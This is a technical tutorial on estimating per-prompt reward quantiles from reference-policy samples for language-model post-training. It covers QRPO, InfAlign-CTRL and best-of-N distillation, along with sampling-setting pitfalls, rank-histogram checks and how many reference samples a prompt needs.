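# Estimating per-prompt reward quantiles from reference-policy samples

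## What a reward quantile is and why it has to be estimated

The reward quantile of a language model's answer is the probability that a fixed comparison model, given the same prompt, produces an answer that scores no higher. An answer with a reward quantile of 0.9 scores at least as high as 90 percent of the answers the comparison model would write. Several recent methods for training language models use this number in place of the raw score. It can't be obtained directly from the comparison model, so these methods have to estimate it from a finite set of that model's answers, separately for every prompt in the training data.

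### The training objective

A prompt $x$ is the text that a user gives to a language model, and a response $y$ is the text that the model returns. Generation is random, so the model defines a probability distribution over whole responses, $\pi(y \mid x)$, called a policy in reinforcement learning. A reward function $R(x,y)$ assigns a number to each response. For code, this number may be the share of unit tests that a program passes. For chat, it usually comes from a reward model, a second neural network trained on human judgments about which of two responses is better.

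Training starts from a model that can already follow instructions, usually because developers have fine-tuned it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). A frozen copy of this starting model serves as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The new policy should earn more reward than the reference policy without moving far from it, since a policy that maximizes an imperfect reward without restraint tends to end in text that scores well and reads badly. The standard objective combines the two aims:

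$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[R(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The KL weight $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence, so a smaller $\beta$ lets $\pi$ move further from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

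This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[e^{R(x,y')/\beta}\big]$$

This follows from writing the objective for a single prompt in terms of $\pi^*$. It equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. Under the optimal policy, the probability of each response is its reference probability times the exponential of its reward over $\beta$, divided by the partition function $Z(x)$, a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities sum to one.

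Adding the same constant to every reward for one prompt multiplies all the exponentials and $Z(x)$ by a common factor, so the optimal policy does not change. Tripling every reward for that prompt has the same effect as cutting $\beta$ to a third. How far the optimal policy moves from the reference policy therefore depends on the spread of the rewards, not their offset.

### Why raw scores do not compare across prompts

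Most reward models learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$ is the logistic function of $R(x,y^+)-R(x,y^-)$. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding the same prompt-dependent constant to both scores doesn't change the predicted preference, so the data don't determine the level of the scores for a prompt. A reward of 2.0 may therefore indicate an excellent answer to one prompt and a mediocre answer to another.

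Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, looked for this in a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness preference data. They picked ten random test prompts, scored 100 reference-policy responses to each, sorted the scores and plotted score against rank. If the model were perfectly calibrated in their sense, each score would equal its rank and every point would lie on the diagonal. For most prompts the points were far from the diagonal, and the distance varied by prompt.

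This check is small, covering only ten prompts and one reward model. Pairwise training doesn't require evenly spaced scores, so a departure from the diagonal is not surprising by itself. The variation between prompts matters more. If the relation between score and rank differs from prompt to prompt, no single rescaling can correct it for all of them, and one value of $\beta$ will change the policy a lot on prompts where the scores are widely spread and very little where they are close together.

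Differences in reward between prompts evidently carry some information about which prompts have the better answers. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) pooled responses to many prompts, kept the 30 percent with the highest scores, and measured how helpful human raters had found them. It then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the mean score of separately sampled reference responses to the same prompt. The subtraction doesn't change any ranking within a prompt, yet the average helpfulness of the kept responses fell for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The test used means, but a quantile also fully removes a prompt's reward level, so anyone who filters a dataset across prompts by quantile should expect a similar loss. This is less of a problem for the KL-regularized objective, because its optimum is a separate distribution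 for each prompt and doesn't depend on comparing answers to different prompts.

### The definition and the estimate

Fix a prompt and consider the rewards that the reference policy's responses to it would earn. Their cumulative distribution function gives, for any reward level $r$, the probability of a response at or below that level:

$$F_{\text{ref}}(x,r)=\Pr_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\{R(x,y')\le r\}$$

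The reward quantile of a response $y$ is this function evaluated at the response's own reward:

$$q(x,y)=F_{\text{ref}}\big(x,R(x,y)\big)$$

The reward quantile has several names. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO), call it the quantile reward. Balashankar and colleagues call their version the calibrated reward, and count a tie with a reference response as half a win. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, describe it as a win rate against the reference policy's responses. "Quantile reward models" estimate something else. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, predicts a distribution of rewards for a single response, meant to capture how far human preferences diverge. That distribution does not depend on the reference policy's other responses.

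An exact value of $q$ would require scoring every response that the reference policy could produce and adding up the probabilities of those at or below $R(x,y)$. For a language model that sum runs over an infinite set of texts. Sampling is the way out. One draws $n$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_n$ from the reference policy for the prompt and scores them. Each scored response is a reference sample, and the share that the response in question matches or beats is the empirical quantile:

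$$\hat q(x,y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{R(x,y_i)\le R(x,y)\}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so the formula is a count divided by $n$. The response being evaluated may come from anywhere, including an existing dataset, a stronger model or the policy in training. The reference samples must come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and can be used only for the prompt they were drawn for.

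Take an invented prompt with $n=10$ reference samples, whose rewards in ascending order are

−1.3, −0.4, 0.1, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 1.8, 2.5, 3.1, 4.7.

Response A has a reward of 2.0. Seven of the ten samples score at or below that, so its empirical quantile is 0.7. Response B has a reward of 3.9, and nine samples score at or below that, so its empirical quantile is 0.9. A third response with a reward of 3.2 would also get 0.9, since no sample lies between 3.2 and 3.9.

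### Uniform for the reference policy

When rewards are continuous, so that ties have probability zero, the quantiles of the reference policy's own responses spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. The reason is almost a tautology. Line up everything that the reference policy might write in order of reward, and draw one response from it at random. The chance that the draw comes from the bottom 30 percent is 30 percent, whatever the rewards look like. Formally, if $F_{\text{ref}}$ is continuous and strictly increasing in $r$, then for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1

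$$\Pr\{q\le\alpha\}=\Pr\{R\le F_{\text{ref}}^{-1}(x,\alpha)\}=F_{\text{ref}}\big(x,F_{\text{ref}}^{-1}(x,\alpha)\big)=\alpha$$

and this is the cumulative distribution function of a uniform variable. The result holds for responses drawn from the reference policy and for no others: quantiles of responses from a better model bunch towards 1. It also gives the person running the estimation a cheap sanity check. Fresh reference responses, ranked against the stored samples and pooled over many prompts, should produce a roughly flat histogram.

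Uniformity has a large practical consequence, because it turns the partition function into a known number. With $q$ as the reward, $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{u/\beta}$ over a uniform variable $u$:

$$Z_q=\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du=\beta\left(e^{1/\beta}-1\right)$$

With quantile rewards, the normalizing constant $Z(x)$ is the same for every prompt and every continuous reward. With raw rewards, one would have to estimate $Z(x)$ as an average of $e^{R/\beta}$, which a few rare, very high rewards dominate. In the QRPO paper, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that for normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1 and $\beta=0.1$, a usable estimate would take on the order of $e^{100}$ samples per prompt, a number with 44 digits. The quantile still needs estimating, but it is an average of zeros and ones, so no single sample can dominate it.

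QRPO uses the quantile minus the constant $\beta\log Z_q$ as a regression target for $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. InfAlign-CTRL, by Balashankar and colleagues, applies a transform such as an exponential to the calibrated reward, then optimizes the result with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. Best-of-N distillation trains a model to reproduce the effect of drawing $N$ responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. It replaces the reward with the logarithm of the quantile, so the optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,q^{1/\beta}$, which is the best-of-N distribution when $1/\beta=N-1$.

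### Unchanged by any increasing rescaling

Replacing every reward $R$ by $m(R)$, where $m$ is any strictly increasing function, changes neither the true quantile nor the empirical one, because $m(R(x,y_i))\le m(R(x,y))$ holds exactly when $R(x,y_i)\le R(x,y)$ does. The function can differ between prompts, because rewards are compared only within a prompt. Using quantiles therefore removes both the arbitrary offsets left by pairwise training and the uneven spreads found in the check on ten prompts.

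In the example, with raw rewards and $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of B against A by $e^{(3.9-2.0)/0.1}=e^{19}$, about 180 million. If another reward model ranked all the responses identically but output the exponential of each score, A would score 7.4 and B 49.4, and the factor would be $e^{420}$. With the empirical quantiles, the factor is $e^{(0.9-0.7)/0.1}=e^{2}$, about 7.4, under either reward model.

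Balashankar and colleagues argue from this property that calibration makes training more robust to how the reward model was learned, as long as the model orders responses correctly. This condition matters because the quantile does not correct the error when a reward model scores a worse answer above a better one. The quantile also discards the size of reward gaps. It never reverses the reward model's order, but two responses with very different rewards receive nearly the same quantile if the reference policy seldom generates responses that score between them.

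Using the reward quantile $q$ as the reward gives $\beta$ the same meaning across tasks. The optimal policy multiplies a response's reference probability by $e^{q/\beta}/Z_q$, so a response gains probability only when $q$ is above $\beta\log Z_q$. For $\beta=0.1$ this threshold is about 0.77, so the top 23 percent of the reference policy's responses gain probability and the rest lose it. For $\beta=0.01$ it is about 0.95, and only the top 5 percent gain. If the rewards are continuous, these figures don't depend on the prompt or the units of the reward.

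An error in the estimate can move a response across this threshold. At $\beta=0.1$, response A's estimate of 0.7 is below the threshold, so the optimal policy would roughly halve its probability, while response B's probability would rise by a factor of 3.7. But A's estimate comes from only ten samples. If one of the three samples that scored above A had instead scored 1.9, the count would have been eight, the estimate 0.8, and the training target would have been to raise A's probability by about a third.

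## Drawing, scoring and counting the reference samples

Reference rewards such as the ten in the example normally come from a batch job that runs once, before training starts. The job takes the reference policy, the reward function and the training prompts, and produces a short list of rewards for each prompt.

### From prompts to stored rewards

The prompt list has to be final before sampling begins, because a prompt added later has no reference samples and therefore no quantile scale. Matrenok and colleagues also filtered their data at this point. Their training code and reward model both cut text off at 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A response that loses its ending does not get a meaningful reward, so they removed every example whose prompt and response together exceeded that limit. This removed less than 1 percent of two chat datasets. In a set of LeetCode programming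 problems, they also removed problems with fewer than 20 test cases, and the two filters together removed less than 3 percent of the set.

The job then submits each prompt to the reference policy $n$ times. The responses don't depend on one another, so the work is easy to split across machines. Matrenok and colleagues used vLLM, an open-source program for generating text from language models. They generated up to 200 responses per prompt in early experiments, but between 1 and 20 in their final runs. The reward function scores each response, and the job stores the scores under the prompt. The quantile is computed from the scores alone, but the responses are worth keeping too, because they all have to be scored again if the reward model changes.

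Sorting each list makes later lookups fast. A binary search finds the position of a new reward among 100 sorted ones in about seven comparisons, and dividing that position by $n$ gives the empirical quantile. Library search functions usually come in two variants, which return the position before or after any equal entries. Counting samples "at or below" the response requires the one that returns the position after them. QRPO's published code doesn't sort the list and instead compares the response's reward with all $n$ stored rewards at once. This gives the same count and takes negligible time with 20 samples.

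### QRPO: a fixed target for each response

The offline version of QRPO works on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts, each with one or more responses from any source. It has four steps.

1. For every prompt and response in the dataset, compute and store the reward $R(x,y)$ and the reference probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$.
2. For every prompt, draw $n$ reference samples, score them and store the rewards.
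3. Start the policy to be trained, $\pi_\theta$, as a copy of the reference policy. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights.
4. Go through the dataset in batches and adjust $\theta$ by gradient descent to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(T-\beta\,\ell_\theta\big)^2\Big],\qquad T=\hat q(x,y)-(1+\beta\log\beta),\qquad \ell_\theta=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

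Here $T$ is the target for the response, and the log ratio $\ell_\theta$ measures how far the policy has already moved on that response. Training code has to recompute $\pi_\theta$ at every step. The target is the empirical quantile minus $1+\beta\log\beta$, where $1+\beta\log\beta$ approximates $\beta\log Z_q$. Matrenok and colleagues drop the $-1$ in $Z_q=\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$ for numerical stability, since $e^{1/\beta}$ is very large for useful values of $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, this changes $\beta\log Z_q$ by less than 0.00001.

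The two policies are identical at the start, so the log ratio is zero and the error equals the target. With $\beta=0.1$, response A from the example has a target of $0.7-0.77=-0.07$, and response B has $0.9-0.77=0.13$. Each gradient step changes a response's log-probability in proportion to the remaining error. A's probability falls and B's rises until their log ratios reach about −0.7 and 1.3, where the loss is zero. Counting one more or one fewer reference sample shifts the target by $1/n$ and the final log ratio by $1/(n\beta)$, which in this example is 1, or a factor of 2.7 in probability.

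The paper's algorithm box puts the square outside the expectation, which would mean squaring the average error. The loss equation and the published code square each response's error before averaging. That is the version to use, because otherwise positive and negative errors would cancel.

In one run at $\beta=0.1$, Matrenok and colleagues trained on a preference dataset whose preferred responses had an average quantile of about 0.91 and whose rejected responses averaged about 0.45. The target log ratio is positive above the 0.77 threshold and negative below it. The preferred responses' log ratios dipped at first but ended up positive, and the rejected responses' log ratios became negative, as the targets required.

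### InfAlign-CTRL: a lookup inside the training loop

The offline version of QRPO has every training response before training begins, so it can finish all its reward-model calls in advance. InfAlign-CTRL, a three-step method from Balashankar and colleagues, cannot do this because it scores new responses during training. It uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that repeatedly generates responses from the current policy, scores them, and makes the better-than-expected ones more likely.

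1. Calibrate: draw $K$ reference samples for each training prompt, score them and sort the rewards. They used $K=100$. When PPO later produces a response, its calibrated reward is the share of the stored samples that it beats, with a tie counting as half a win.
2. Transform: apply a fixed function $\Phi$ to the calibrated reward.
3. Run PPO with $\Phi(\hat q)$ in place of the reward and the usual KL penalty.

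The choice of $\Phi$ depends on how people will use the finished model. If they take one response per prompt, the identity $\Phi(u)=u$ is optimal for the win rate against the reference policy. If they draw $N$ responses and keep the best, only the upper quantiles matter much, and Balashankar and colleagues use the exponential $\Phi(u)=e^{tu}$ with a positive $t$. For safety training, Balashankar and colleagues assume an attacker who samples repeatedly and picks the worst response, so they use $-e^{tu}$ with a negative $t$, which gives more weight to the lower quantiles.

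They could choose $t$ without training any model. For continuous rewards, the quantiles of the optimal policy's responses have a density proportional to $e^{\Phi(u)/\beta}$, whatever the reward model and the reference policy. Integrating this density gives the win rate and KL divergence for each candidate transform. The best calculated values were $t=5$ for best-of-2, $t=10$ for best-of-4 and $t=-10$ for worst-of-4. The values for best-of-4 and worst-of-4 also performed best when the team trained real models.

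An exponential transform makes the lookup more sensitive. With $t=10$, one stored sample out of 100 changes the transformed reward by about 10 percent anywhere on the scale. With the identity transform, it changes the reward by 0.01.

### How the best-of-N methods estimate the quantile

Best-of-N distillation needs the logarithm of the quantile, and the two best-known versions count slightly differently. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) counts reference samples that score at or below the response, as QRPO does. Its loss has two parts. One is supervised training on the best of $N$ reference responses, which needs no quantile. The other samples a response from the policy being trained and rewards it with $\log\hat q$. The exact best-of-N formula also has a correction for reference responses that tie, but Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues dropped it after finding that it made no significant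 difference. One passage of the paper prints the reward without the logarithm, but the derivation requires it and a later section includes it.

For a news-summarization task, Sessa and colleagues used 16 reference samples per prompt during training. Every 500 steps, they used 32 to measure how close the policy was to the best-of-N distribution. They call the plain count very effective even with few samples, but point out that the best-of-N probability contains $q^{N-1}$, so the effect of errors in $q$ grows with $N$. With their $N=8$, a count of 15 instead of 14 out of 16 multiplies a response's target probability by $(15/14)^7$, or about 1.6.

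They also tried replacing the count with a second language model that predicts the quantile. A response beats one random reference sample with probability $q$, so a classifier trained on many such comparisons with the standard cross-entropy loss should learn to output $q$. This needs only one reference sample per prompt and batch, because the classifier also learns from similar prompts, whereas a count uses only the samples for its own prompt. On the summarization task, the learned model led to results very close to those of the 16-sample count. This evidence comes from a single comparison on one task, and the team describes the approach as naive.

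J-BOND, the practical algorithm in the BOND paper, uses only two samples, drawn from a slowly updated copy of the policy. A count out of two can only be 0, 1 or 2, which is too coarse for estimating $\log q$, where $q$ is the response's quantile. J-BOND therefore gives a response a reward of $-\log 16$, about −2.77, if it scores below both samples, and zero otherwise. This happens with probability $(1-q)^2$, so the average reward is $-\log 16\,(1-q)^2$. The constant 16 makes this equal to $\log q$ at the median, where both are −0.69. They are also close at $q=0.1$, −2.25 against −2.30. Near the top, the average reward is much flatter than the logarithm, −0.03 against −0.11 at $q=0.9$, so it barely distinguishes good responses from very good ones. Google DeepMind nevertheless used J-BOND to train several of its open Gemma models.

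Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, count only the reference samples that score strictly below the response. Writing $F$ for the probability of such a sample, the best-of-N probability of a response is

$$\pi_{\text{BoN}}(y)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\binom{N}{i}F^{\,N-i}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^i$$

where $i$ is the number of times that $y$ itself turns up among the $N$ draws. Any particular long text is so improbable that usually only $i=1$ matters, which leaves $N F^{N-1}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. The method estimates $F$ from $M$ reference samples, takes the logarithm and trains with PPO. Amini and colleagues also tried a simpler objective, $(N-1)$ times the average of $\log F$ minus the KL divergence, and report that it performed competitively. The logarithm of a count is a biased estimate of $\log F$, although the bias vanishes as $M$ grows, and a response that beats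 no stored sample would get a reward of minus infinity unless the code puts a floor under the count.

### Settings that have to match

All of these estimates assume that the stored samples come from the reference policy. A language model's distribution over responses depends on the settings of the generating software as well as the model's weights. The software divides the model's raw scores for the next token by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a lower temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. Top-$p$ restricts each choice to the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches $p$, so a value of 1 excludes nothing.

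Matrenok and colleagues drew their reference samples with temperature and top-$p$ both set to 1.0, since $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the loss is the model's unmodified probability. In early experiments, they found that a lower temperature and a smaller top-$p$ made the reference rewards less varied and the trained models worse. They give no figures for this, but the direction is as expected.

Suppose rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a lower temperature halves the standard deviation without moving the mean. A response with a reward of 1 has a true quantile of 0.84, but ranked against the low-temperature samples it gets 0.98. A response with a reward of −1 gets 0.02 instead of 0.16. Every quantile except the median moves closer to 0 or 1. The formula for $Z_q$ no longer holds either, because the quantiles of the reference policy's responses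 are no longer uniformly distributed. At $\beta=0.1$, about 36 percent of these responses would lie above the threshold for gaining probability, instead of 23 percent. If the lower temperature also raised the average reward, many quantiles would be too low instead. Drawing more low-temperature samples doesn't correct these errors, because the estimate converges to the quantile under the low-temperature distribution.

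Defining the reference policy as the model at temperature 0.7 is consistent, provided that the log ratio and the KL penalty also use probabilities at 0.7. Top-$p$ below 1 is harder to accommodate because it gives some responses a reference probability of zero, which makes their log ratio infinite.

These mistakes are easy to make. For evaluation, Matrenok and colleagues sampled from their Llama-based model with a temperature of 0.6 and a top-$p$ of 0.9, which they took from the model's default configuration file. If the sampling software reads that file, it will use the same settings for the reference samples unless someone overrides them. A difference in sampling settings can also inflate evaluation results. If someone ranks responses generated at temperature 0.6 against reference samples generated at 1.0, even the untrained model's average rank may not be 0.5.

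Other settings matter for the same reason:

- **Maximum length.** If the limit for reference samples is shorter than for the responses to be ranked, some reference samples lose their endings, their rewards probably drop, and everything else looks better than it is.
- **Chat template and end marker.** Chat models expect special markers around each turn, and they stop when they generate an end-of-sequence token. Matrenok and colleagues found popular models whose configuration files named the wrong end token, so that they kept generating past the end of the answer. Reference samples from such a setup would run on to the length limit.
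- **Prompt text.** For the LeetCode problems, they added to each prompt the imports and helper definitions that would run before the model's code. Reference samples drawn with the original wording would have been answers to a different prompt.
- **Reward function.** The same version has to score both sides. GPT-4 had annotated one of their chat datasets, UltraFeedback, but QRPO's rewards all came from a single reward model, ArmoRM, for the dataset's responses as well as the reference samples. For code, the machine that runs the tests is part of the reward function too, since a slower one may time out on programs that would otherwise pass.

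The quantile's insensitivity to rescaling can mislead when the reward model changes. If a new version adds 0.6 to every score, the quantiles stay the same as long as both the training responses and the stored samples get new scores. If only the training responses do, response A rises from 2.0 to 2.6 and beats eight stored samples instead of seven, which puts its quantile above the 0.77 threshold.

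### Checking the ranks of fresh responses

Checking whether fresh reference responses produce the expected flat histogram catches many of these mismatches. For a prompt with $n$ stored reference rewards, we generate one fresh response from the reference policy, score it, and count how many stored rewards lie below its reward. If everything matches, this rank is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to $n$.

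The proof needs only symmetry. The fresh reward and the $n$ stored ones are independent draws from one distribution, so swapping any two of them changes nothing about their joint probabilities. Statisticians call such variables exchangeable. Each of the $n+1$ rewards is therefore equally likely to be the lowest, the second lowest, and so on up to the highest. Without ties, the fresh one has rank $k$ with probability

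$$\Pr\{\text{rank}=k\}=\frac{1}{n+1},\qquad k=0,1,\dots,n$$

This is exact for any $n$, even 1. Weather forecasters use the same plot, the rank histogram, to check whether an observation looks like one more member of a set of forecasts. Simulation-based calibration applies the idea to test Bayesian inference software.

The probability in the formula is taken over both the stored samples and the fresh one, so the histogram should pool ranks from many prompts, with one fresh response for each. Many fresh responses to a single prompt will not give a flat histogram, because the stored list is fixed and its gaps are uneven. In the example, far more than one eleventh of the reference policy's responses might fall between 3.1 and 4.7. If $n$ differs between prompts, adding a random number between 0 and 1 to each rank and dividing by $n+1$ gives a uniform value for every $n$. Ties should be broken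 at random.

With 2,000 prompts and $n=19$, each of the 20 ranks should occur about 100 times, with a standard deviation of about 10. A rank that occurs 130 times is worth checking, because that is about three standard deviations too many. A formal test uses the chi-square statistic, which is the sum of the squared differences from 100, divided by 100. Under a perfect match, it exceeds 30.1 about 5 percent of the time.

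The shape of a histogram that fails suggests where to look. The figures in the last column are for normally distributed rewards and $n=19$.

| Histogram | Stored rewards are | Possible causes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to the right | too low | Truncated samples, wrong chat template | Mean half a standard deviation too low: average rank 12.1 instead of 9.5 |
| Rises to the left | too high | Someone discarded the worst samples, or used a later checkpoint | Mean half a standard deviation too high: average rank 6.9 |
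| U-shaped | too close together | Lower temperature or top-$p$, repeated random seeds | Half the correct spread: about 19 percent at each end instead of 5 |
| Humped | too far apart | Higher temperature, samples from several models in one list | Twice the correct spread: under 1 percent at each end |

Repeated seeds give the most extreme U-shaped distribution of ranks. If all $n$ stored samples are copies of one response, a fresh response beats either all of them or none, so its rank can only be $n$ or 0.

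A flat histogram is weaker evidence than a bent one because errors in opposite directions can cancel when the ranks are pooled. For instance, stored rewards might be too high for short prompts and too low for long ones. Plotting prompt categories separately can reveal such errors. The number of stored samples also limits what the histogram can show. With $n=1$, which Matrenok and colleagues used for one of their chat datasets, the histogram has only two bars, and a symmetric error in the spread leaves both at 50 percent.

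The fresh responses must also come from a separate run. Ranking each stored sample against the others for its prompt produces every rank exactly once, so the histogram of ranks is flat however bad the samples are. A separate run that uses the same script is still a weak check, because a wrong temperature would affect both runs equally and leave the histogram flat. It is better to generate the fresh responses with the code that computes $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ during training, and to set the temperature, top-$p$ and template explicitly.

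## How many reference samples a prompt needs

Matrenok and colleagues trained their best models on one chat dataset with a single reference sample per prompt, while Balashankar and colleagues stored 100 per prompt. The number needed depends more on whether training averages out the errors in the quantile estimates than on how large each error is.

### The error of one estimate

Take a response whose true quantile is $q$. Each reference sample scores at or below it with probability $q$, so the indicator $X_i$ for sample $i$ is 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise. Its mean is $q$. Since $X_i^2=X_i$, its variance is $q-q^2=q(1-q)$. The samples are independent, so their variances add, and dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$:

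$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat q)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}q(1-q)=\frac{q(1-q)}{n},\qquad \operatorname{SE}(\hat q)=\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

The standard error (SE) is the typical distance between the estimate and the true quantile.

| Reference samples $n$ | Standard error at $q=0.5$ | Standard error at $q=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

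Halving the error takes four times as many samples. The formula depends only on $n$ and $q$, not on the reward model, its scale or the prompt. The error is largest at the median and shrinks as $q$ approaches 0 or 1.

In practice $q$ is unknown, and substituting $\hat q$ for it works badly when $n$ is small. A response that beats all ten samples would get a standard error of zero. Exact binomial confidence intervals avoid this. Response A from the earlier example beat seven of ten samples, so its 95 percent interval runs from 0.35 to 0.93. Response B beat nine, and its interval runs from 0.55 to just under 1.

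These wide, overlapping intervals understate how well ten samples separate A from B, because both counts use the same stored rewards. The difference between the two estimates is the share of samples whose rewards fall between those of the two responses. If the true quantiles are 0.7 and 0.9, this difference has a standard error of 0.13, compared with 0.17 if each response had its own set of ten samples. Sampling error can't reverse the order of two responses to the same prompt, because the better-scoring response beats every sample that the other one beats, but it can give them the same estimate. This happens often with $n=1$, because the estimates differ only if the single sample's reward falls between those of the two responses.

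### A bound for all responses to a prompt

The standard error applies to one response chosen in advance. InfAlign-CTRL needs more than that, because PPO keeps generating new responses to a prompt and looks all of them up in the same stored list. Balashankar and colleagues therefore bound the largest error anywhere on the scale. They use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, named after the three statisticians who proved its first version in 1956. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the reference samples,

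$$\max_{y}\,\big|\hat q(x,y)-q(x,y)\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 95 percent confidence, $\delta=0.05$ and $\log(2/\delta)=3.69$, so with $n=100$ the bound is $\sqrt{3.69/200}=0.136$. A maximum error of 0.05 takes $3.69/(2\times 0.05^2)$, or about 738 samples. At the median, an ordinary 95 percent interval for a single response with $n=100$ is plus or minus 0.098, so covering all responses at once makes the interval only moderately wider.

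The bound covers one prompt. To cover 10,000 prompts at once with the same confidence, one can divide $\delta$ by 10,000, so that the chances of failure still add up to at most 5 percent. Then $\log(2/\delta)$ rises to 12.9, and the bound for $n=100$ loosens from 0.136 to about 0.25. Restoring a bound of 0.136 for every prompt would take about 350 samples per prompt, and a bound of 0.05 would take about 2,600.

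Few people need a guarantee this strong. With 100 samples each, at most about 500 of the 10,000 prompts should have an error above 0.136 anywhere on the scale, and a training run can usually tolerate that. The stricter figure matters to someone who uses each prompt's quantiles separately, for instance to decide which prompts to discard. The bound is loose for small $n$. It is 0.30 for 20 samples, and for a single sample it is 1.36, which is uninformative because no error can exceed 1.

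### Why a single sample can be enough

With $n=1$, the empirical quantile is 1 if the response scores at least as high as the single reference sample, and 0 otherwise. This estimate is very noisy but unbiased. For example, a response with $q=0.9$ scores at least as high as the reference sample 90 percent of the time, so its estimate averages 0.9. QRPO can use this estimate because QRPO's loss is a squared error.

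Write $c=1+\beta\log\beta$ for the constant in QRPO's target and $\ell_\theta$ for the log ratio, as before. For a fixed response, averaging the loss over possible draws of the reference samples gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat q-c-\beta\ell_\theta)^2\big]=(q-c-\beta\ell_\theta)^2+\frac{q(1-q)}{n}$$

The cross term vanishes because $\hat q-q$ has mean zero and does not depend on the policy. This leaves the loss with the exact quantile plus a variance that does not depend on $\theta$, so changing $n$ raises or lowers the loss without changing which $\theta$ minimizes it.

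Matrenok and colleagues instead justify the squared error by arguing that the noise in the target is roughly Gaussian by the central limit theorem. This can't be right for the run with $n=1$, where the noise takes only two values. But the argument above does not depend on the shape of the noise, because the mean always minimizes expected squared error. That argument does require the target to be linear in $\hat q$, so it fails for the logarithm and the exponential.

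To recover the average, the network also has to give similar responses similar log ratios. The average is taken over many possible draws, but a real dataset contains one draw per prompt, and a network with enough capacity could memorize each noisy label. Suppose the training set has 1,000 similar responses, all with quantiles near 0.9 and each labelled from its own single sample. About 900 have the label 1 and 100 have the label 0. If the network gives them all the same log ratio, the best fit is the log ratio for a quantile of 0.9, and the average label has a standard error of only 0.0095.

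QRPO's training setup suits this kind of averaging. Matrenok and colleagues went through the data only once, so the network had little chance to memorize individual labels, and each step combined responses to 128 prompts. Even with one reference sample per prompt, the noise in a batch's average label is at most $0.5/\sqrt{128}=0.044$. More passes would average out more noise only if each pass drew new reference samples, because a response gets the same label every time the stored samples are reused.

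With plentiful prompts there is even an argument for keeping $n$ at 1. Suppose the budget allows $B$ reference samples in total, spread over $B/n$ prompts, with one training response for each prompt. If true quantiles vary between prompts with variance $v$, the average label has variance

$$\frac{n\,v+\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}{B}$$

which is smallest for $n=1$. A sample for a new prompt adds information about both the prompt and the quantile, whereas another sample for an old prompt improves only the quantile. This calculation is for an overall average, so it is only a rough guide to training, and it stops being useful once the prompts run out.

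The learned quantile model in the BOND paper relies on the same averaging of individual wins and losses.

### What a small β demands

Unbiased noise is harmless only if there is enough data to average it out, and the amount needed grows quickly as β falls. The target log ratio is $(\hat q-c)/\beta$, so its standard error is the quantile's standard error divided by β. A standard error of 1, which corresponds to an error of a factor of about 2.7 in the target probability, requires $q(1-q)/\beta^2$ samples.

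The table gives this formula's results for a response exactly at QRPO's update threshold. QRPO raises the probability of responses above this threshold. Matrenok and colleagues got their best results on general chat with the smallest β, 0.0003.

| β | Threshold | Reference-policy responses above it | Samples for a standard error of 1 in the target log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.770 | 23% | 18 |
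| 0.01 | 0.954 | 5% | 440 |
| 0.001 | 0.993 | 0.7% | 6,900 |
| 0.0003 | 0.998 | 0.2% | 27,000 |

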